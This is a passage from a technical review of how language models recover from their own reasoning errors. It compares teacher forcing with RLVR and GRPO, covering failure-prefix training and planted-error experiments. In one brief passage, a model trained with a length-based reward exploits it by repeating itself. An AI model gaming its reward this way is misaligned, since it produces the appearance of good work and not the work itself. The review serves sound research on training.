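| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are small for a test with 13 problems, and on another competition GPT-5 did slightly better when shown a wrong solution. The damage to the smaller models is clear, and it persisted when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. When a model itself correctly rejected the solution, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when shown no solution.

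The wrong solutions came from a few selected models, so most of the models tested were given other models' mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse over repeated rounds of revising its own solutions, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved. It is therefore too simple to say that thinking fixes self-conditioning. Qwen3-32B lost much of its accuracy here, even though its model family showed no effect in the running-sum task. A full argument for a wrong answer is harder to ignore than a bare number from an earlier turn, especially when the model is prompted to examine the argument.

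### Copying or unfamiliar prefixes

Self-conditioning and exposure bias are easy to confuse because in both cases an early error makes later ones more likely. The usual account of exposure bias is that a prefix containing an error is unlike the training text, so the model predicts poorly after it. According to the self-conditioning account, the model has seen many such prefixes in training and accurately predicts that more errors will follow.

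| Test | If prefixes are unfamiliar | If the model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are common in training text | little harm | substantial harm |
| Larger models that predict better | less harm | as much harm or more |
| Kind of new error | no particular resemblance | resembles the earlier errors |
| More training on uncorrected mistakes | less harm | more harm |

The Codex experiment addresses the first test. Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy examples had worsened the model's output only because they were unlike its training data. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because public code contains plenty of poor work and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Their reasoning supports the copying explanation, though they did not measure how common those bugs were.

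The Codex gap grew with model size, and so did self-conditioning in the running-sum task. If the wrong totals had caused harm only because they were unfamiliar, the largest models should have handled them better, as they did long contexts. In *Contextual Drag*, however, the largest proprietary models were the least affected by wrong solutions. They may have learned in later training to correct mistakes, which would reduce copying without making them worse at predicting text.

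Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, to test whether a model's solutions resemble an earlier wrong attempt. Every solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written without it. An unfamiliar prefix might lower accuracy, but its unfamiliarity wouldn't explain why the new errors resemble the old ones in structure.

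The unfamiliar context probably also causes some of the errors. Long conversations in which an assistant gives dozens of wrong totals and nobody objects must be rare in training data, so the histories that Sinha and colleagues constructed were unusual as well as wrong. A good control would be a history that is equally unusual but correct, such as one with the right totals in an odd format. Serval's irrelevant text comes close. It contained no mistakes to copy, yet over 400 steps it made the counter fail in every run. An unusual context can therefore cause a first error by itself. Once the counter was wrong, the model usually continued from the wrong value.

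The explanations also call for different training. If the problem is unfamiliar prefixes, training on text that contains the model's own kind of errors should help. If the problem is copying, the steps after those errors must also be correct, because training on errors followed by more errors would strengthen the habit. DAgger meets this condition because its expert supplies the right next step after each mistake. RLVR has no such expert, so it can reinforce a correction only if the model sometimes writes one on its own.

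## Whether reinforcement learning removes the mismatch

RLVR trains a model on prefixes it wrote itself, but the model learns to continue them well only if it makes the relevant mistakes during training and the reward distinguishes better continuations from worse ones.

### The two objectives

Let q be a question, y a trace of T tokens that ends in an answer, and π(y_t | q, y_<t) the probability that the model gives to token t after the question and all earlier tokens. The two methods then have these objectives:

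SFT: maximise E[log π(y₁ | q) + … + log π(y_T | q, y_<T)], with y from the reference traces

RLVR: maximise E[r(q, y)], with y from the model

E stands for the average over questions and traces, and the reward r is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The resemblance is clearer in the direction in which each method moves the parameters:

SFT: E[∇log π(y₁ | q) + … + ∇log π(y_T | q, y_<T)], with y from the reference traces

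RLVR: E[A × (∇log π(y₁ | q) + … + ∇log π(y_T | q, y_<T))], with y from the model

Both methods adjust the probability of each token given its prefix. SFT makes every reference token more probable. RLVR multiplies the whole sum by the advantage, A, which is positive for attempts that did better than average and negative for the rest.

Only RLVR trains on prefixes that the model wrote, and each appears in training about as often as the model writes it. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 58 in 2% of its attempts, about 2% of its training attempts contain that error. But RLVR only grades the whole trace and doesn't show the model the right next token, as SFT does.

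### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues used the same kind of objective in 2015, with BLEU or ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, as the reward. Their method, MIXER, starts with teacher forcing and hands the sentence over to the model from the end backwards:

1. Train on whole sentences by teacher forcing.
2. Keep teacher forcing for all but the last two or three words. Let the model write those, and train them with REINFORCE on the score of the full sentence.
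3. Lengthen the model's part by two or three words, train again, and repeat until the model writes everything.

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" compared MIXER with two methods that also put the model's predictions in the prefix but keep the reference word as the target. One was scheduled sampling, and the other fed a weighted blend of the model's most probable words into the next step.

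| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU-4) | Captions (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 13.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 12.2 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
| Blended predictions | 12.8 | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| MIXER | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

In translation, scheduled sampling, which uses no reward, achieved about 80% of MIXER's improvement. In summarisation, neither method without a reward helped. When Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER to maximise ROUGE, its summaries scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of teacher forcing. When they trained it to maximise BLEU, its summaries scored 9.3. Both versions had trained on their own prefixes, which suggests that much of MIXER's advantage came from training on the score used in the test.

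### Group-relative policy optimisation

A common algorithm for RLVR is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the advantage of each attempt is

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

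The model can still learn from this crude signal both to avoid a mistake and to correct it, even though the reward identifies neither step. Suppose that four of eight attempts at 17 × 24 contain the slip 17 × 4 = 58. In one of them, the model rechecks the product and reaches 408, while the other three end at 398. The four attempts without the slip all succeed. With five successes, the advantages are about +0.77 for a success and −1.29 for a failure. The recheck occurs only in a successful attempt, so it becomes more probable. The slip occurs in one success and three failures, whose advantages sum to about −3.1, so it becomes less probable.

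Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a similar argument for whole traces. Flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, but if sound reasoning does so more often, GRPO should make sound reasoning more common. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from two AIME competitions. When attempts were scored only on the answer, the original model caught up after enough attempts. When another model also had to judge the reasoning correct, the RLVR model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

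This is good evidence that rewarding final answers can improve the reasoning steps, but it doesn't show whether the model made fewer mistakes or corrected more of them. Wen and colleagues also report that ordinary SFT on traces from RLVR models could reproduce those models' ability to generalise. If teacher forcing can pass on the improvement, matching the training prefixes to those the model generates may not have been the main reason for it.

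### The growth of long traces

Traces often grow longer and contain more checking during RLVR, which a defender of the method can cite in its favor. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this growth in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Under RL, the traces kept growing until they reached the 16,000-token limit. Many then ended without an answer, and accuracy collapsed.

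Yang and colleagues stabilised trace length with a reward function that rewards correct traces more when they are short and penalises wrong traces less when they are long. With enough training, the 8-billion-parameter model exploited this reward by repeating itself on hard questions. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it explored fewer approaches. A penalty for repetition reduced the problem. Because repetition can lengthen a trace, a longer trace is weak evidence that the model recovers better from its errors.

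Self-correction also depended on the SFT that preceded RL. RL raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by more than three percentage points after SFT on long traces, but hardly at all after SFT on short ones. SFT and RL together reached 59.4% when the long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, and 52.4% when they came from a short-trace model that the researchers prompted to plan, solve and reflect in turn.

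Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues show how RL can lengthen traces without changing how a model handles errors. In *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2026), they trained small transformers to multiply 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training answers were long and gave every running product, while the rest gave only the result. After next-token training, the model wrote long answers a quarter of the time when sampling, and its accuracy was about 62.5%, as one would expect if the long answers were always right and the short ones were guesses. When it always took the most probable token, it wrote short answers and did no better than chance, even after more than ten million examples.

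If the next round of training keeps only the correct answers, the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, because long answers are twice as likely to be correct. If the model learns to match that share, the next three rounds raise it to 57%, 73% and 84%. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% within a few RL iterations, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

Teacher forcing had already produced a model that could write 50 steps from its own prefixes with almost no errors. RL made it write out the steps more often. The task is much simpler than mathematical reasoning, but the same mechanism could explain part of the growth in real traces, because correct solutions with careful working may be rare in the pretraining text.

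RL can also lower the error rate by dividing the work into smaller steps. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) found this in small models that reason over a series of frames. On one task, RL increased the smaller model's average from 3.34 frames to 4.53 and reduced the errors per frame. The longer chain was more reliable because each step was easier. Supervised training left the average number of frames between 3.3 and 3.4.

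Systems built on reasoning models can now produce very long final arguments without errors. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. The proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. However, the finished proofs don't show how many attempts, corrections or checks they took, so we can't use them to estimate the error rate of a single trace.

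### What RL inherits

RLVR usually starts from a model that has learned almost everything by teacher forcing, and it can reinforce corrections only if that model already writes them occasionally.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, prove a related limit for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting model. Let p be the chance that the starting model earns a reward, R the largest reward, and λ the weight of the penalty. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the starting model and the best penalised model give to any set of traces, is at most

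(e^(R/λ) − 1) × p

If R and λ are both 1 and p is 0.1%, the distance is below 0.2%, so early wrong steps remain about as common as before. If λ is 0.1 instead, the bound is about 22, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound when the penalty is strong or successes are extremely rare. Rare successes are a problem even without a penalty. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups.

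A single reward for a long trace also gives little information about each step. If a 10,000-token trace fails because of one wrong line, GRPO also makes the thousands of correct tokens less probable. Over many attempts, the effects on tokens that occur equally often in successes and failures should cancel out, but longer traces make this average noisier. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a second model finds the first wrong step and training rewards the text before it. The simplest version encouraged models to write more steps than necessary, so the paper's method excludes the end of that text from the reward. The method should help a model avoid a first mistake, but it does not by itself teach the model what to do after one. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but it needs a teacher model.

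On some tasks, the reward may not improve the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's traces short at every token and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. The answer came to depend less on the trace in 19 of the 40, and by the end of training it hardly depended on the trace in 18. On tasks of this kind, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well.

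These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who used a much larger model and competition problems that are hard to solve without intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues also found that the trace became more important on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A small amount of SFT on good traces before RLVR also helped. RLVR seems to improve the reasoning mainly when the reward depends on it. If a model can answer without its trace, RLVR does little to reward correcting mistakes there.

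### Longer than the training attempts

RLVR removes the mismatch only for lengths that the model reaches in training. Developers cap the length of attempts because generating them takes a lot of compute. A model trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens may later write 30,000, and most of its prefixes will then be longer than any it generated during RLVR. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) notes that an attempt cut off before its answer normally gives no feedback on accuracy. It proposes putting several problems in one attempt, so that the answers completed before the cut-off still count.

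Raising the cap on response length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *R-Horizon* (2025) followed a model through RL with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and finally 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by 36.6 points on single AIME problems, but by only 9.1 on pairs of problems combined into one task. In the last stage, the answers became much longer, but accuracy improved little on either kind of task.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested the effect of training on longer problems more directly. They joined school mathematics problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. Qwen2.5-3B solved 82.8% of single problems, so if errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of chains of two and 56.7% of chains of three. It solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. RL on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two only to 39.4%, whereas a curriculum that began with single problems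 and then added chains of two raised it to 56.2%.

| Problems in chain | Before RL | After curriculum up to five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

All the training was on-policy, so practice on the model's own prefixes was not enough when those prefixes were short. Training only on chains of five also failed. At a success rate of 3.6%, a group of eight attempts would contain no success about three quarters of the time. The curriculum worked because each stage made success at the next stage more common.

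Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of earlier results. Exposure bias is another possible cause, because a model trained on single problems rarely has to start a problem after writing a solution to another. Substituting a previous answer into a problem may also make the problem itself harder. Motwani and colleagues didn't compare self-written first solutions with reference ones, so these causes can't be separated using their experiment.

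### Training from wrong prefixes

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still failed on 7,500 training problems. In 128 attempts at each problem, the model never failed on 2,455 and failed one to seven times on another 2,147. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, and if it succeeds 99% of the time, 85% contain none.

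Kim and colleagues' method, failure-prefix conditioning, starts the model's attempts partway through a mistake:

1. Choose a problem that the model nearly always solves, and one of its rare wrong attempts.
2. Cut the attempt at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. Let the model continue from each cut several times.
3. Keep the prefix from which it succeeds closest to half the time, because GRPO's signal is strongest there.
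4. Run ordinary RLVR from the problem plus this prefix.

Searching for the best place to cut each wrong attempt raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Cutting every wrong attempt in the middle worked almost as well, reaching 44.3%. Training with ordinary RLVR on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on the whole training set reached 40.9%. RLVR on an equal number of harder problems, which the model solved about half the time, reached 44.0%.

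The recovery tests are more informative. Kim and colleagues took 131 problems that every model solved only some of the time, and made each model continue from parts of its own earlier attempts. The table shows accuracy without a prefix and after the first 30% of a wrong or a correct attempt.

| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
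| RLVR, nearly solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| RLVR, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, chosen cut | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, cut in the middle | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Ordinary RLVR made the model no better at continuing from its own wrong attempts, although all the training text was on-policy. After training on harder problems, the model was more accurate overall but lost more accuracy after a wrong prefix. If the mismatch in prefixes were the whole problem, ordinary RLVR should have reduced this loss. Making wrong prefixes common in training did help, much as DAgger made the edge of the track common in training for the kart game.

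However, the models trained on failure prefixes also benefited less from correct ones. Before this training, accuracy was 32 points higher after a correct prefix than after a wrong one. Afterwards, the difference was 19 points when prefixes were cut at chosen points and 16 when they were cut in the middle. The models may have learned to rely less on any earlier work, since the training included no correct prefixes to penalise unnecessary doubt. Accuracy still fell as the wrong prefix got longer. The prefixes differed between models because each model continued its own mistakes, and the experiment covered only one small model.

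Kim and colleagues later collected new failures from the improved model and trained again. The average rose to 45.0%, while more training on the old failures brought no further gain. One would expect this if the old prefixes no longer represented the model's mistakes.

*MiRL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use the command line. Training from prefixes that contained particular kinds of misbehaviour made the agents repeat them less often after new prefixes. RL that rewarded only the outcome did not consistently reduce these misbehaviours, although it nearly eliminated one, the failure to produce commands that run.

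### RL after corrupted traces

If RL inherits the faults of teacher forcing, a model that first learns from wrong reasoning should remain worse after RL. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), using OLMo-2-1B and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They inserted one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, into the first or last calculation of a solution and carried the result through to the end. In some versions, only the reasoning or only the final answer was wrong. Varying these choices and the share of corrupted solutions gave 361 training sets, including one with no errors.

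Accuracy after SFT did not predict accuracy after GRPO. After SFT alone, the share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases. The worst corrupted set lowered this share by 43.6 points before GRPO and by only 1.8 points after.

SFT was still useful. GRPO without it reached only 35%, partly because the model had not learned to format its answers as the grader required. SFT on eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, raised the result to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and the reasoning from RL. But eight similar examples with correct sums led to 60.9%. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation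 between runs.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) supports the main result. RL worked about as well after SFT on wrong traces as after SFT on correct ones, but it worked very poorly after SFT on traces shuffled so that they no longer matched their problems. A model can apparently unlearn false steps more easily than it can learn from traces unrelated to the question.

Luo and colleagues found more lasting damage when they trained small models on 8,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, even though the traces were correct. Misra and colleagues' solutions were a few lines long and capped at 512 tokens during GRPO, and the model often succeeded by chance. RL has fewer successes to learn from when traces are long and unstable. Misra and colleagues also measured only final accuracy, so the model may have stopped making the planted errors without learning to recover from them.

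In other settings, the initial SFT matters greatly. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about invented people by combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. SFT on the combined task gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but 18% on questions with new relations, and subsequent RL barely helped. When SFT had instead taught the two skills separately, RL on the same combined questions brought large gains. Both RL runs used prefixes the model had written itself, so the difference came from what the model could do before RL.

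### Comparing SFT and RL

The best test would be to train one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL, then measure each copy's error rate at each position after correct and incorrect prefixes. Most comparisons instead count errors by type or measure accuracy on longer tasks.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compared RLVR with SFT on worked solutions, using 7-billion-parameter models and probability problems. It found that RLVR reduced mistakes in derivation, copying and arithmetic more than SFT did, with the largest advantage in derivation. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that RL reduced planning and strategy errors more than slips such as miscalculations. A bad plan can make a solution wrong from its first line, so by preventing bad plans, RL may reduce later errors without making the model any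 better at continuing after an error.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) suggests that RL and SFT sometimes do equally well. It examined a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 20 physics problems where training helped most. The original model produced 721 wrong attempts, compared with 240 after RL and 214 after SFT. Both methods also roughly halved the number of factual errors per wrong attempt. Teacher forcing can fix missing knowledge, and the choice of prefixes would matter little for this.

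*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped similar solutions to competition problems and counted the groups. RL reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, while SFT increased the number of distinct correct ones. RL can therefore improve accuracy by steering a model away from wrong solutions at the start, so it doesn't need to recover later.

The clearest difference between RL and SFT as tasks get longer comes from *MEM1* (2025), which studies agents that answer several questions over many turns. It compares an agent trained by RL on two-question tasks with one trained by SFT on high-quality examples, some of which had one or three questions. The table shows the paper's total scores divided by the number of questions.

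| Questions in the task | RL, score per question | SFT, score per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0 |

The SFT version's score collapsed between four and six questions, while the RL version's declined gradually. Exposure bias predicts this pattern, because the SFT version was never trained on its own text and would drift further from its examples in longer tasks. But the two versions also differed in their reward and in the behaviour they learned, and longer tasks contained more questions to keep track of. The RL version's score per question still fell by more than two thirds between one question and 16, so training on its own text did not prevent a decline on longer tasks.

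## Can a reasoning model recover from a wrong step?

The worst case of the quadratic bound and LeCun's formula both require mistakes to persist. If a model instead repairs a share c of its errors, only the rest count against the final answer, and LeCun's formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − (1 − c)e)ⁿ

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps correctly completes 37% of 100-step solutions if it repairs none of its errors, 61% if it repairs half, and 90% if it repairs nine tenths.

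Exposure bias predicts poor recovery, but a model may also fail to recover because it can't compute the right step. If it computes 17 × 4 as 58 every time, recomputing the product will not help.

### Planting a wrong step

Most experiments on recovery follow the same procedure:

1. Take the beginning of a solution and change one step so that it is wrong.
2. Put the altered text at the start of the model's own answer or trace, so that the model continues it as if it had written it.
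3. Compare the accuracy of the final answers with accuracy on the same problems without the change.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could recover from an inserted error. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, such as writing 15 instead of 1.5 or dividing instead of multiplying, before the model continued. In a second version, every model continued the same altered openings, which a different model had written. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

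| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

Only the first two models were marketed as reasoning models, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still solved more than 40% of the problems when their own opening contained an error. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate. After an opening that used 1.5, Llama 3.3 pointed out that the figure in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the overtime rate from $15 to $12. Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have. The three smallest models, however,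 came close to never repairing errors, as LeCun assumes.

QwQ recovered much better from openings it had written itself than from openings in another model's style, after which it often failed to start its usual self-checking. Unfamiliar text therefore hurt it, but this is the reverse of ordinary exposure bias, in which a model does worse after its own text. Reinforcement learning may have tied QwQ's self-checking to the style it practised in. It doesn't always have this effect, since R1 recovered almost equally well from both kinds of opening.

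In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used harder problems and longer mistakes. They collected 53 competition problems, each with a wrong first step of 1,355 tokens on average, and placed that step at the start of the model's trace. Most of the eight reasoning models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy. The largest, Qwen3-235B, solved 47.2% of the problems with or without the wrong step.

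Each of the 53 problems is worth 1.9 points, so these losses correspond to about two to six problems. Liao and colleagues kept a wrong step only if two smaller models had both failed to recover from it, so the set contains unusually difficult errors, which makes the losses larger. But the problems were also so hard that even the best model failed on more than half of them without a planted error. This makes the losses smaller, because a planted error can't lower the score on a problem that the model would have got wrong anyway.

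A second experiment by Liao and colleagues produced a much larger gap. They used the explanation at the end of a correct solution as the first step of a new trace, either unchanged or with its answer changed by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. But the correct version contained nearly the whole solution, so the gap includes the help it gave as well as the harm from the wrong answer.

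*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* argues that the first step matters most, whereas *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) argues that late errors do more damage. The second paper tests the effect of position more directly, because it inserted one error, based on the models' natural mistakes, at different points in correct solutions. Both effects are plausible, since a wrong plan can misdirect everything after it and an error near the end leaves the model little text in which to notice it.

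### Returning to the problem

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested only problems that a model could already solve, so that difficulty would not affect the result. They cut each model's trace and inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem. A model that continued from the inserted text would answer the wrong question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%.

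Recovery had little to do with ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest scores on mathematics benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Training method did not neatly predict recovery either. AM-Thinking-32B had gone through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, whereas Qwen3-1.7B was distilled from larger models.

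Reinforcement learning looks better when the models compared share a starting point. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 recovered 60.6% of the time, while two models trained from it with reinforcement learning recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time. Yet when Kim and colleagues applied ordinary RLVR to the same starting model, it became no better at continuing from its own wrong attempts. The training data differed, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but returning to the question after an irrelevant passage is probably easier to learn than finding a flaw in a relevant one.

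Li and Goyal also found that students inherit poor recovery from their teachers, even when the students train only on teacher traces that reach the right answer. Because all the students train on such traces, neither prefix mismatch nor wrong answers can explain why some teachers produce worse students than others.

A model may be able to identify a bad passage and still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, asked R1-distilled models of 7 to 70 billion parameters whether a passage addressed the question they had been given. The models usually answered correctly, but they often continued the same passages when the researchers inserted them into the models' own traces. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a full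 wrong solution raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed well below what the models achieved starting from scratch.

### Right answers from uncorrected traces

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer without correcting its trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted simple errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of three R1-distilled models and Qwen3-4B. They then checked the trace's conclusion and the model's final answer separately. In one case, the error led the trace to conclude $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18.

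On GSM8K, the R1-distilled models corrected a wrong trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error in the trace but still gave the right answer. On MATH-500, such hidden corrections made up 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself in the trace in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

Hidden corrections also occurred on new problems that the researchers had generated, which suggests that the models were not just recalling memorised answers. They still occurred when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left the models only the corrupted trace, which rules out the possibility that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. The models could still have recalculated from the trace, because a line that reads 3 + 4 = 6 still contains the 3 and the 4.

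Hidden correction counts as recovery because the final answer is right. Counting phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" would miss it, so researchers can't measure recovery that way. But the answer after a trace is usually short, so hidden correction is more likely to work for a school problem with a few additions than for a long argument in which hundreds of lines depend on the error.

*SecondChance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents. It restarted them after an error and recorded both whether they corrected it and whether they recovered completely. Without help, no model recovered completely in more than 21% of runs in any of the three test environments. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task successfully left the original error in place. Some of the agents' mistakes in the benchmark are irreversible, whereas a reasoning model can always recompute a line.

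### Errors in the model's own turn

Tsui tested whether models fail to correct errors because they don't know better. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) presented the same wrong solution in two ways: as part of the user's message, or as the beginning of the model's own reply. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it has the knowledge it needs. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

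Across 14 models without reasoning training, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in the user's message. With that drop, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of them in its own reply.

The blind spot probably comes from the training text. In five ordinary sets of fine-tuning data, the median example contained no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76%.

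This is good evidence for part of the exposure bias explanation, namely that a model trained on text without corrections can fail to correct errors it could otherwise identify. But supervised fine-tuning largely removed the problem, so the model needed training text that showed corrections, though it didn't have to write that text itself.

The result also may not apply to errors that a model makes on its own. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer for the rest. Tsui argues that planted errors are therefore needed to distinguish a failure to use knowledge from a lack of it. That is a sound defence of the method, but it means that the 64.5% figure describes errors that models know how to correct, which may be a small share of the ones they make.

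### Continuing a model's own failed traces

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected traces in which Qwen3-4B failed problems from AIME 2026. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the traces they show, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but past a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

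This result is consistent with the persistence of errors that LeCun's argument requires, but the length limit could also explain it. The prefix and continuation together could total at most 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, a similar benchmark, the model's attempts averaged about 7,680 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. After a late cut, the model had even fewer tokens left to find and repair a mistake.

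Jeon and colleagues tried to redirect the model by inserting text at the cut. "Wait" made little difference, perhaps because reasoning models' traces already contain it so often. The instruction "Resolve this concisely", sent as a new user message, helped far more, and even an empty user message improved accuracy. The procedure also closed the unfinished trace and made the model write an answer, so some of the benefit may have come from finishing in time. With a limit of about 24,000 tokens, ordinary attempts by the two Qwen3 models tested were as accurate as attempts corrected this way.

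Other evidence suggests that models can often still change a wrong answer late in their reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five reasoning models at 75% of their length and had the models rewrite the rest. On the same problems, the models reached their original answer again 45% to 96% of the time when it was right and 14% to 62% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. So at least 38% of the new endings to wrong traces reached a different answer, though some of those answers were also wrong.

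*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed traces from the last valid step before the first mistake. Some then reached the right answer, which shows that the model could still have solved those problems from that step but went wrong through an unlucky choice at the next one. Measuring how much damage that choice did would also require restarting the traces just after the mistake.

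### Errors that models do not notice

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) restarted models at the first wrong step in a reasoning trace. It tested four models without reasoning training, on problems that each model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in each trace. On a benchmark with human labels, it had picked exactly the right step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

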